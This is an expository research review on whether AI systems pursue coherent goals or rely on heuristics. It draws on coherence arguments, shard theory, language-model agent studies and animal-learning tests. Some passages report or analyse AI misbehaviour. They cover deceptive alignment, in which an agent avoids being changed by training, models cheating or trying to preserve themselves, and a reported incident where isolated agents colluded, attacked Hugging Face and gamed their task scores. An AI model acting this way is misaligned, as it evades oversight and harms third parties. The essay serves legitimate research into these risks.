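The result is barely informative for a single decision, because any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the softmax of the scores $V(a) = \ln \pi(a)$, so some utility function always fits. It becomes informative when the same $V$ has to fit many decisions. The log-odds of choosing A over B must then equal $V(A) - V(B)$ regardless of the other options, and the differences between pairs must be consistent. For example, if the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, they must be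 2 for A over C.

### Choices that go round in a circle

When the weights depend on the context, that agreement can fail. Suppose that there are three outcomes and two drives with these scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

When A and C are both on offer, only drive 2 is active. Otherwise, only drive 1 is active. An agent that takes the higher-scoring option chooses A over B (2 to 1) and B over C (1 to 0). But it chooses C over A (3 to 0), because drive 2 is active for that choice.

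Suppose the agent has A and will pay one coin to swap for something it prefers. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts each time and ends with A again, three coins poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent has no coins left. Philosophers and economists call this a *money pump*.

If both drives always have a weight of 1, the totals for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 3. The agent pays one coin to swap A for C and then refuses further offers, so the cycle is gone.

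With softmax choices, the log odds show how inconsistent the agent is. For any fixed utility function, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero, because

$$[V(A)-V(B)] + [V(B)-V(C)] + [V(C)-V(A)] = 0.$$

With the switching drives, they are 1, 1 and 3, which sum to 5. A researcher could run the same test on a trained network, but the test needs at least three options. The maze experiments mainly compared two destinations, the cheese and the corner, so they could not reveal a cycle.

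### How drives could become consistent

One proposed route to consistency is bargaining. In the comments on nostalgebraist's essay, Pope suggested that maximizing expected utility, for a human, would look like a "negotiated equilibrium" among many different values. The three outcomes show how this could work. Suppose that each pair comes up once, and add up what each drive scores:

| Way of choosing | A or B | B or C | A or C | Total for drive 1 | Total for drive 2 |
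|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context switches the drives | A | B | C | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed equal weights | A | C | C | 2 | 6 |
| A bargain | A | C | A | 4 | 3 |

Under the bargain, the agent takes C instead of B, and drive 1 loses 1 point. In return, the agent takes A instead of C, and drive 1 gains 2 points. Drive 1 does better than it did when the context decided, and drive 2 does no worse. The choices no longer cycle, since the agent ranks A above C and C above B. Fixed weights of 1 for drive 1 and 0.5 for drive 2 give the same ranking, with totals of 2 for A, 1.5 for C and 1 for B.

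This is an instance of a general result. A policy maximizes a weighted sum of the drives' scores, with fixed weights, if no other policy or random mix of policies would raise one drive's score without lowering another's. Bargaining therefore leads towards a single utility function, but which one depends on what each drive could get without a deal. Equal weights would leave drive 1 with 2 points, fewer than it had before, so bargaining would not lead to them.

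Some critics doubt that shards in a brain interact in such a sophisticated way. Such a deal requires comparing situations in advance, which drives that only react to what is in front of the agent could not do. They would need at least a shared model of the world that predicts which situations will come up.

With such a model, a single drive could also produce a lasting pursuit without any deal. Suppose the drives score a plan's eventual results instead of just the next option. The agent has A, and the trader offers C, which activates drive 2. The model predicts that the agent will later exchange C for B, when drive 1 is in control. Drive 2 therefore favors the plan to take C and send the trader away for good. The agent then keeps C permanently, even though drive 2 is active for only one of the three pairs. If the agent had started with B, drive 1 would have been active first, and the agent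 would have taken A and sent the trader away. People do something similar when they arrange in the evening for money to leave their account before they can spend it.

An agent that notices the cycle can also reflect on how much each outcome matters to it and stick to the answer. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) examines when agents should act on their current utility function and when they should refine or revise it first. Here each trip round the cycle costs three coins, so if reflection costs the equivalent of 12 coins, it is worthwhile when the agent would otherwise expect to make more than four trips.

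Reflection does not have to produce one fixed ranking, though, because it takes place in some context, and the drives active then may influence the result most. Turner's parent reflects and ends up with a better description of a love that still depends on context. *Broad Picture of Human Values* tries to reconcile shards with a deep utility function that all people share, connected with flourishing and stable across cultures, even though people's behaviour and stated preferences vary. Reflection could uncover such a function if it exists. Otherwise, people would have to construct a ranking as they reflect, and different people might construct different ones.

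Training could also penalise inconsistency directly. If it included the three swaps and penalised each one, gradient descent would favour changes that avoided the penalty. Giving drive 2 the same weight in every context would do this, but so would removing drive 2 or adding a rule against swapping twice in a row. Such a rule would be another heuristic and would leave the drives unchanged. This kind of training therefore pushes a network to be consistent in the cases it covers, but it doesn't determine which goal the network ends up with. Researchers have begun to measure how consistent large language models are.

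Separate drives could become one through what Richard Ngo calls *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The mouse's tendencies to go to the top right and to go to the cheese could both be special cases of going wherever the cheese is most likely to be. In training, the top right was the best guess before looking closely, so a mouse with this single goal would head there until it saw the cheese clearly, then go to the cheese. The maze network often walks past visible cheese to an empty corner, so it hasn't combined its tendencies in this way.

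### A generator of heuristics

Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that training in varied enough conditions will push agents towards becoming *wrapper-minds*, agents in which one fixed goal directs everything else they do, however complicated the rest of the system is. Ruthenis accepts that explicitly pursuing a goal is slow, that heuristics often do as well in familiar conditions, and that shards are a real stage in an agent's development.

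Let R stand for whatever the training rewards. Ruthenis argues that a collection of drives that usually leads to R, such as the mouse's pull towards the top right, will fail to do so in some environments. If training includes many such environments, it will keep correcting the drives. Ruthenis concludes that only an agent that explicitly represents R and pursues it would need no more correction. Any other goal would sometimes use up resources that the agent needs for R, so training would eventually remove it.

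A critic replied in the comments that this combines two questions, how an agent's motivation is structured and what the agent is motivated towards. A wrapper-mind that cares about something other than R could work out what the training rewards and perform just as well, so its performance in training would not distinguish it from one that cares about R. The critic also considered the argument close to a tautology, because if an agent doesn't end up pursuing R, a defender can always say the environments weren't varied enough.

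Ruthenis then offered a different version, in which the environment is too varied for the agent's memory to hold all the heuristics it would need. The agent then has to produce new heuristics as it goes along, so training has to build a *generator* of heuristics as well as the heuristics themselves. The generator would take precedence over any single heuristic, since it would have to suppress or rewrite the ones that stopped working. Ruthenis allowed that the generator might emerge from the interaction of shards and need not be a fixed goal with everything else subordinate to it.

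The critic agreed that capable agents would need to adapt in this way, but didn't think the generator would have to be in charge. The drives could use it when necessary. For example, one heuristic might be to think about how to return to a familiar situation whenever the current one seems strange. The generator would produce some suggestions, the agent would store the useful ones, and the drives would keep working as before.

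The two then disagreed about what purpose training would give the generator. Ruthenis argued that training would build a generator only if it helped to achieve R. For example, if an agent is rewarded for winning races, using its generator to find better ways of racing strengthens both the generator and the habit of using it for racing, while using it to find better doughnut recipes earns nothing and strengthens neither. The critic replied that evolution presumably spread people's ability to plan because it helped their ancestors to have descendants, yet people use it for many other purposes. An agent with an equally flexible ability might learn to avoid further correction before training had tied that ability to R. Ruthenis answered that evolution acted on humans for a very long time before they could escape its influence, and that training would likewise have some time to act.

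Neither side has measured how fast these processes would run, so the matter remains open. The critic's point about structure seems right, because an ability to generate heuristics can serve many drives as easily as one. But neither position gives much support to sceptics of deceptive alignment, since both describe agents that contain many learned heuristics and could still scheme. Ruthenis expects training to aim the generator imperfectly, at something that resembles R, and thinks deceptive alignment would remain possible. The critic describes an agent that knows exactly what training rewards, doesn't care about it, and uses this knowledge to avoid being changed.

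### Do coherence arguments predict minds with fixed goals?

The money pump is the simplest of the *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that a rational agent must act as if it had a single utility function. In the best-known theorem behind them, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices between gambles maximize the expected value of some utility function if the agent can compare any two gambles, never has cyclic preferences, and meets two further conditions.

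In the comments on nostalgebraist's essay, Vladimir Nesov explained why many people expect advanced AI to be a wrapper-mind. Consistent decisions seem to imply one, and training seems to favour one. An AI that started with looser values might also build or become one later, because anything else would use the universe's resources less efficiently. Nesov agreed that human values are not like this, but thought people might eventually want to build a wrapper-mind to manage the universe for them.

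The essay treats wrapper-minds as the thing to avoid. People can come to love things they had never heard of, or lose a faith and later regain it. In nostalgebraist's view, people care about things as they appear on their map of the world, and that map can change. An AI whose values could change in this way might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion, whereas one with a fixed goal would not be.

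Turner went further and said wrapper-minds were extremely unlikely to arise. He asked why consistent decisions should imply one, and noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had observed a trained system with a single goal active in every context.

Several reasons support Turner's view of the theorem. The theorem describes agents that meet its conditions but doesn't show that training produces them. It can also fit almost any behaviour if the outcomes are described in enough detail. If "A when C was available" and "A when B was available" count as different outcomes, the agent with the two drives has no cycle in its preferences, and one utility function accounts for all its choices. The theorem then doesn't predict what the agent will do next. An agent also doesn't need a complete ranking to keep its money. It could remember that it already had A and refuse to pay to get back to where it started.

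Even where the theorem applies, it describes choices, not the mechanism that produces them. One commenter compared this to classical physics, where calculating a ball's path from the forces at each moment gives the same answer as finding the path for which a quantity called the action is stationary. Similarly, a civilization whose members bargain with each other might act as if it had one goal, even though no part of it contained that goal. The commenter thought the difference mattered for safety because a small error in a wrapper-mind's utility function could ruin everything, while a small error in the design of one member might still allow an acceptable bargain.

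But values that change with context are not automatically safer. Another commenter imagined an AI that maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and from then on maximizes staples. Its goal depends on its input, so it isn't a wrapper-mind, but it would be just as dangerous. Most ways a goal can depend on its surroundings don't involve moral argument or persuasion. The maze network similarly shows that a system without a single goal can still be good at reaching the wrong place. Deceptive alignment would require a drive that looks much further ahead than the maze network's drives do, and that is active, or has made lasting arrangements, whenever the deception has to be maintained. This is a much weaker requirement than a fixed utility function, and it would fit what Joe Carlsmith calls messy goal-directedness.

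## Language-model agents on long tasks: shallow steps and sustained pursuit

The maze network's drives only have to last for one maze, but a language-model agent may work on a single task for hours. Such an agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes text, which may include a command to a tool such as a search engine. A surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Each token takes one forward pass, so a long task can take hundreds of thousands of passes. Each pass may use only simple rules, as the arithmetic studies suggest, but we can't infer from that whether the agent as a whole pursues a goal.

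### A lookup table of circuits

A forum essay from March 2026 tries to explain why current language models don't seem to pursue goals ruthlessly. In 2019, its author would have expected systems this capable to be almost uncontrollable optimizers. The essay compares a language model to a giant lookup table that stores small circuits instead of answers. Each circuit is a short computation, limited by the number of layers. The model can hold a huge number of circuits because they share neurons, and a shallow process selects which ones to run. Unlike the entries in Block's machine, these circuits can pass their results to each other.

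The author expects this to make alignment easier because a shallow circuit is too simple to contain a plan, so training can strengthen the good circuits and weaken or delete the bad ones. The author guesses, very speculatively, that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them. Alignment would then depend mainly on how much computation developers use for it. The author also thinks that when models cheat or try to preserve themselves, they seem to be trying one more strategy rather than following a larger plan.

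Several commenters accepted the description but not the conclusions. One issue was how much information passes from one step to the next. Attention heads let the model read its own internal states from earlier tokens, so a long computation isn't limited to the ten or so bits that each written token carries. If the model reaches a decision in layer 10 while writing one token, it can use that decision from layer 11 onwards while writing any later token, even if the decision never appears in the text. Each such step moves at least one layer up, so after about 100 layers the chain can continue only through written tokens.

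Another commenter pointed out that even circuits as simple as logic gates can be combined into arbitrary programs, which undermines the idea of checking them individually. A model that used only 1,000 circuits, in sequences of ten, could run $10^{30}$ different sequences, a quadrillion times the author's guess of a quadrillion circuits. In the Sokoban network, for example, the filters only copy values between neighbouring squares, but together they find and reject routes.

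The author recognises that long written reasoning lets a model chain many circuits together, which complicates the theory and may even make it irrelevant. Agents on long tasks rely heavily on such reasoning, so the essay's argument is weakest for the systems that cause the most concern.

### Rare tasks

Tom Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished draft of April 2026, is about what models can do rather than their circuits. It proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity should therefore predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. Cunningham's example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. A typical language model should be far better at chess than at chmess, while a typical person might be only somewhat better.

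A model can still do a rare task if it can break the task into common ones. Few people have asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each part is a common kind of question. Cunningham also suggests, in a passage he has marked for correction, that long tasks are hard for models because such tasks are more likely to contain a rare part. If each part independently has a 98% chance of being common enough, the chance that every part is common enough is 82% for a task with ten parts and 13% for one with a hundred.

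The theory needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the results. Otherwise, a defender can explain any success by saying that the training data must have contained something similar. Failure on rare tasks also wouldn't show that a model doesn't search. The Sokoban network plans routes, but it could not plan in a game with different rules without more training.

Other papers reject the lookup-table comparison itself. *Against LLM reductionism* grants that it has some truth, but cites evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that findings about models' internal computations make the comparison increasingly hard to defend, because training a model to predict the next token does not determine how it makes the prediction.

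### Do errors point in one direction?

If a model pursued the wrong goal consistently, its errors should be consistent too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance.

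Suppose that a question has four options and A is correct. Write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure the error as a squared distance. The table shows four ways of answering:

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40%, the others 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
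| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and tested some of these models on programming tasks. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared answers to the same question. Answers with reasoning longer than the model's median for that question were more incoherent than the others but about as accurate. The main multiple-choice results use a formula based on logarithms, but squared errors gave similar results.

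Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained transformers to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. But these networks learned by copying an optimizer's steps, much as the chess network learned from Stockfish's evaluations, so they may not fail in the same way as a network that searches.

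Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. This would help the sceptic, but it depends heavily on how they define incoherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that their technical definition is uninteresting and that they blur it with the ordinary meaning of the word. The last row of the table supports this criticism, because that model makes only one kind of mistake yet scores 90% on incoherence. Under the squared-error formula, a system that gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs has an error-incoherence equal to its share of right answers. A system that behaved well in 99% of runs and pursued the same hidden goal in the rest would therefore score 99%.

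A commenter on that critique asked how agents could be getting more incoherent when the industry expects them to stay coherent over ever longer tasks. Both can be true because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the total error falls. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.6 to 0.1 while its variance stays at 0.4, its total error halves, but its error-incoherence doubles from 40% to 80%.

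Other critics question the interpretation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that some of the results also fit a hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but objects that a single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The study also used tasks with clear targets, where Hägele and colleagues believe the training objective matched what people wanted. They worry that where it doesn't match, the resulting bias would account for most of the error as models improve. Correcting random errors would not remove this bias. When they averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change. In the third row of the table, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.72 to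 about 0.02 and leave the squared bias at 0.48. An agent acting in the world usually can't average its actions, because it can't undo them and try again.

### Choices that fit a ranking

Coherence arguments concern a different kind of consistency, whether an agent's choices fit one ranking of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average and a variance. Let $d$ be the average for outcome $x$ minus the average for outcome $y$, and $s^2$ the sum of the two utilities' variances. The fitted probability of choosing $x$ is $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are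 0.5, this probability is about 84%.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were preference cycles, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

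Larger models were also less likely to accept futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. This is relevant to deceptive alignment because a scheming system must have preferences about whether training changes its goals. But Mazeika and colleagues stress that their results do not show current models actively resisting such changes.

Critics doubt that these choices reveal values. One critic tried some questions by hand and found that GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured one position on the list in every question, whatever the options were. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the results, so a model that always picks the second option counts as indifferent. They reply that models express indifference by picking the same position when they have to choose, as a person might always tick the first box. That is plausible for close choices, but less so when one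 option is clearly more important.

The results may also depend on how much the model reasons before answering. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* quotes Mazeika saying that these exchange rates are much closer to one-to-one when models reason first. An agent on a long task reasons a lot, so utilities fitted to quick answers may be a poor guide to what it does.

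A model's answers to survey questions also may not match the decisions it makes in practice. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues propose working from decisions instead. They ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would do, then find the preferences that would best explain its decisions.

As with the mouse's score, even a perfect fit would not be evidence of search, because a single rule such as "prefer whatever saves more lives" never produces a cycle. A fit to short, separate questions also would not rule out drives that become active only in other contexts, such as several hours into a task.

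### Effort towards a given goal

A model may rank one outcome above another without making much effort to bring it about. The goal-directedness scores that Everitt and colleagues gave models in toy-block tasks measure this effort. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings had a typical error of 10%. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 centimetres high, comparing one reading of each identifies the taller about 67% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each raises this to about 90%.

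Every model took fewer readings for such a tower than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, and this ranking mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests effort is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell far short of what its abilities allowed.

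A model with a low score may still have goals. The test measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt, and training may have taught the model to finish quickly or keep its answers short. Like the maze network, it may be balancing several tendencies. The tests also date from spring 2025, and later agents have been much more persistent.

### Sustained joint pursuit

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Over several days, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly looking for ways to get passing scores on their tasks, but some risked failing their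 own task to help the group.

This behavior shows an optimizing system in the wide sense, because many agents with different tasks kept working towards the same result despite setbacks. It does not show whether each forward pass applies only shallow heuristics or whether some contain a search like the Sokoban network's.

The incident counts against the March essay's impression that models misbehave only opportunistically, not as part of larger plans. It less clearly contradicts Hägele and colleagues, who expected models to exploit flaws in how people score them. One striking incident also can't show how often agents fail this way rather than at random.

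An agent can also search across many forward passes even if no single pass performs a search. If it writes down three plans, estimates how well each would achieve the task, and carries out the one it rates highest, it has searched, even if simple rules produced every token. Its objective may also be explicit, because the task is written in the text it reads, and an engineer could change its goal by editing that text. In this respect, the agent fits the 2019 definition of a search-based optimizer better than the Sokoban network does.

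This counts as search only if the written plans affect the choice. A model might settle on a plan within its forward passes and then write a comparison that justifies it, much as Claude said it carried the one although its circuits had done something else. Researchers could test this by changing the written scores and checking whether the agent chooses a different plan.

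## From rats to networks: tests for telling habits from the pursuit of goals

Researchers who change the scores in an agent's written plans to see whether its choice changes too are using an old method from animal psychology in a new way. Psychologists can't ask a rat why it presses a lever, so they change something that matters to a rat seeking food but not to one pressing out of habit, and see whether the rat's behavior changes. Watching an animal work for food is not enough to tell the two apart. Rajcic and Søgaard mention Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson's argument that only strict laboratory conditions can show whether an animal acts intentionally.

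### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may have learned that pressing brings food, or it may have learned only to press, because food strengthened that response in the past. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. The two look the same during training.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell habits from the pursuit of goals. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and also received a second food that did not depend on pressing. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with illness, away from the lever, so that the experimental group came to dislike the lever's food and the control group came to dislike the other food. The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. The experimental group pressed less than the control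 group, whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or in alternation within each session.

Each part of the design excludes a simpler explanation. Both groups had learned to dislike a food, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. Pressing the lever never delivered a food the rats had already learned to dislike, so the habit of pressing had no chance to weaken more in one group than in the other. To press less, a rat had to combine two facts it had learned separately: pressing brings this food, and this food is now unpleasant.

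*Stimulus control of habits* shows why the lever must deliver no pellets during the test. One group of rats had learned to dislike the sugar pellets they worked for, and another group had not. Both groups pressed equally while the lever delivered nothing. When it delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. An experimenter who ran only the test with pellets might have concluded that these rats were goal-directed, when they were only learning from receiving pellets they disliked.

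Long training can remove the effect. Adams (1982) gave rats either 100 or 500 rewarded presses before spoiling the food. The rats with 100 presses then pressed less, but those with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. An animal can therefore do the same thing for a different reason later in its training.

The amount of training doesn't reliably show whether behaviour is habitual, though. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats given a choice between responses that earned different foods remained sensitive to the foods' value after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats trained for at least 100 sessions still pressed less for alcohol if they had just had some. By contrast, in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats were sensitive to the outcome's value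 after one session but soon became insensitive when the lever's appearance signalled each trial. So we can't infer that a network runs on habits just because it has trained for a long time.

A rat that passes the test has stored what pressing the lever leads to and takes account of what that outcome is worth now. This doesn't require search, because one stored link and one updated value are enough. "Goal-directed" in this literature is therefore a weaker description than "search-based optimizer", although it does require something like an internal value for outcomes.

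### A planning task with two steps

Experimenters who spoil a food can observe one change per animal. Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a task for people that gives evidence trial by trial. The player first chooses A or B. Choosing A leads to state a on 70% of trials and to state b on the other 30%, and choosing B reverses these odds. In each state the player chooses between two more options, each of which pays with a probability that drifts between 25% and 75%.

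The unusual transitions are the most informative. Suppose a player chooses A, lands in state b and wins. A player who habitually repeats winning choices will choose A again. A planner will notice that state b looks good and switch to B, because B usually leads there.

If $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ are the estimated values of the two states, the planner calculates

$$Q(A) = 0.7\,V(a) + 0.3\,V(b), \qquad Q(B) = 0.3\,V(a) + 0.7\,V(b).$$

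Suppose both values start at 0.5 and each result moves an estimate halfway towards 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. After the win in state b, $V(b)$ is 0.75, so $Q(A)$ is 0.575 and $Q(B)$ is 0.675. The habitual player keeps a single estimate for each first choice. Its estimate for A rises to 0.75 and its estimate for B stays at 0.5.

Researchers call the planner *model-based*, because it uses a model of where each choice leads, and the habitual player *model-free*. Not everyone equates habits with model-free learning. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) mentions recent accounts that link habits to repetition instead.

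There is strong evidence that people plan when they know the structure of the task, perhaps with some influence from habit. However, planning gives them almost no advantage. In simulations from *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the habitual player on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also uses simulations to show that planning brings no advantage in this task.

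An animal has little reason to plan under these conditions, so Akam and his co-authors examined a simpler task with larger differences in probability. The usual transition happens on 80% of trials, and each state has only one option. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner gets a reward on 64.9% of trials and the habitual player on 59.4%.

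### Habits that imitate a planner

The simpler task also rewards a more sophisticated kind of habit. Consider four rules:

- After a win in state a, choose A.
- After a loss in state a, choose B.
- After a win in state b, choose B.
- After a loss in state b, choose A.

None of the rules mentions where A or B leads. The table shows what each kind of player prefers after choosing A, if it had no preference beforehand:

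| What happened after A | Repeats whatever paid | Planner | Four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, win | A | A | A |
| State a, loss | B | B | B |
| State b, win | A | B | B |
| State b, loss | B | A | A |

The four rules match the planner in every row and win more often than the simple habit. Except just after a swap, following them leads to the better choice 80% of the time, and so to a win on about 60% of trials. Akam and colleagues note that a well-trained animal therefore has the incentive and the experience to learn them.

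A researcher can detect this imitation by checking whether choices depend on earlier trials, because the four rules depend only on the last trial, while the planner's estimates also reflect earlier ones. A better imitation keeps a running estimate of which state is currently the good one. If it begins undecided, one win in state a raises its probability that a is the good state to 80%, and a second win there raises it to 94%. It then follows a fixed rule, choosing A if state a is probably good and B otherwise. It never works out where its choices will lead, yet they closely resemble the planner's over many trials, and it wins about as often.

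Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two by fitting a model of each player to the data, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials. People typically do about 200 trials, and a real subject may mix strategies or follow one that matches neither model exactly. Akam and colleagues doubt that habits of this kind explain most of the results from people, who have little practice and know how the task works. Such habits are a greater risk with animals, which often train for much longer.

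Even the simplest habit can look like planning if researchers analyse the choices carelessly. Suppose that state a is the good one, so B is the wrong choice. An unusual transition followed by a win then happens after 4% of choices of A but 16% of choices of B, so the trials with this combination include many wrong choices. The habitual player mostly makes wrong choices when its preference is weak and it is likely to switch soon anyway. Its switches after these trials then look like a planner's response to the transition, although the player ignores transitions. In the simulations, correcting for whether each choice was the right one removed the false signal.

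One remedy is to swap the transitions as well. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a task in which the common transition occasionally becomes the rare one, so a win in state a no longer indicates which choice to make next. According to the paper, this prevents the habit-like strategies, which is a little too strong. A player could track which state is good and which choice usually leads there, and store the right choice for each of the four combinations. Akam and colleagues said more cautiously that swapping the transitions makes such strategies much more complex.

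By that stage the habit is hard to tell from a plan. The player has to know where its choices lead, and it looks up an answer that the planner would calculate with two short sums. Akam and colleagues suggest that the difference between model-based and model-free learning is better seen as a spectrum.

### What a result can rule out

A rat that stops pressing for spoiled food has learned more than "press here". A player who switches after an unusual win is doing more than repeating rewarded choices, and one who still plays well after the transitions swap is not using the four rules. Each result rules out particular heuristics, but none rules out all of them, because a list of rules like Block's table could match the planner's answers in any finite set of test conditions.

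A good test changes how many rules such a list would need and how likely training is to have produced that list. Researchers should therefore work out which heuristic would do best on their test, then add a condition in which that heuristic fails. They can rarely do this for every heuristic a large network might have learned.

Failing a test does not prove that behavior is habitual either. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food may be acting from habit, or it may be able to plan but not yet dislike the food enough to stop, so experimenters check the strength of the aversion separately. A network that can plan may likewise fail because it represents the situation incorrectly or because the problem is too large for it to solve.

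Researchers have proposed or tried six kinds of test that could separate the two descriptions of a network:

| Test | If the system searches | If it relies on heuristics | An ambiguous result | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | Its skill carries over at once | It keeps to the old behaviour until it retrains | It mixes the two goals, or training already covered the new one | Language-model agents |
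| Devalue an outcome | It stops acting to get the outcome, without further experience | It carries on | It does less of everything, or one of its rules uses the outcome's value as an input | Rats and simulated learners |
| Allow more computing time | It solves harder problems | Its answers change little | The extra time lets its rules combine or pass information further | The Sokoban network |
| Read and edit its plans | It follows the edited plan | The edit has no more effect than a random one | The edit changes what it perceives instead of what it plans | The Sokoban, maze and Leela chess networks |
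| Present new combinations | It solves most of them, up to some size | It fails where no rule applies | One general rule covers them all, or they are too hard for any planner of its size | The Sokoban and Leela networks |
| Compare the lengths of the two descriptions | A goal plus facts about the world is shorter | A list of rules is shorter | The lengths are about equal, as for a thermostat | A triangle moving on a grid |

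The tests can give different results because they measure different abilities. The Sokoban network would pass the tests of computing time, edited plans and new combinations but fail the test of changed rules, so someone who ran only that last test would have missed its search.

### Changing goals and comparing descriptions

A language-model agent's goal is easy to change because it is written in the prompt. The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift includes simulations in which the goal switches. For example, an agent might manage a portfolio of shares for high profits in one phase and for low emissions in another. When asked at the end what their goal was, agents that had drifted in the setting with only a goal switch almost always described a hybrid, such as a balanced portfolio that makes good profits and has low emissions. GPT-4o mini was the only model that named the competing goal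 outright.

A hybrid goal is consistent with both descriptions. An agent that searches might have combined two instructions into one objective, while an agent that relies on heuristics might still have habits from the earlier phase. An agent's reports may also differ from what guides its trades, so it would be better to compare its trades with those of an agent that had only ever had the new goal.

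Description length needs no experiment on the network, only a record of its behaviour. Xu and Rivera discuss a measure by Vanessa Kosoy, which one can write in simplified form as

$$g(\pi) = \max_u \left[\,\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(u)\,\right].$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, $u$ is a goal, and $\pi'$ ranges over all policies that serve the goal at least as well as the actual policy $\pi$. If a goal takes 1,000 bits to specify and the shortest such policy takes 50,000, the score for that goal is 49,000. A thermostat's goal might take 90 bits and its rule 100, which gives a score of 10.

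Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because it involves every possible goal. It also shares a weakness with Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, because a very short program can contain a planner that tries every plan. Unless the measure also penalises running time, it will therefore give low scores to systems that steer well. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* applies description length to habits and planning, and tests the idea on simulations of the two-step task.

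### Devaluing an outcome for a network

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* has already applied the rats' experiment to a simulated agent. The agent earned a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then going to the food tray. After moderate or extensive training, the simulation changed the value of the food to −1. The modellers were checking a theory of how rats behave, and they already knew how the agent worked. Using the test to discover how an unfamiliar network works is harder.

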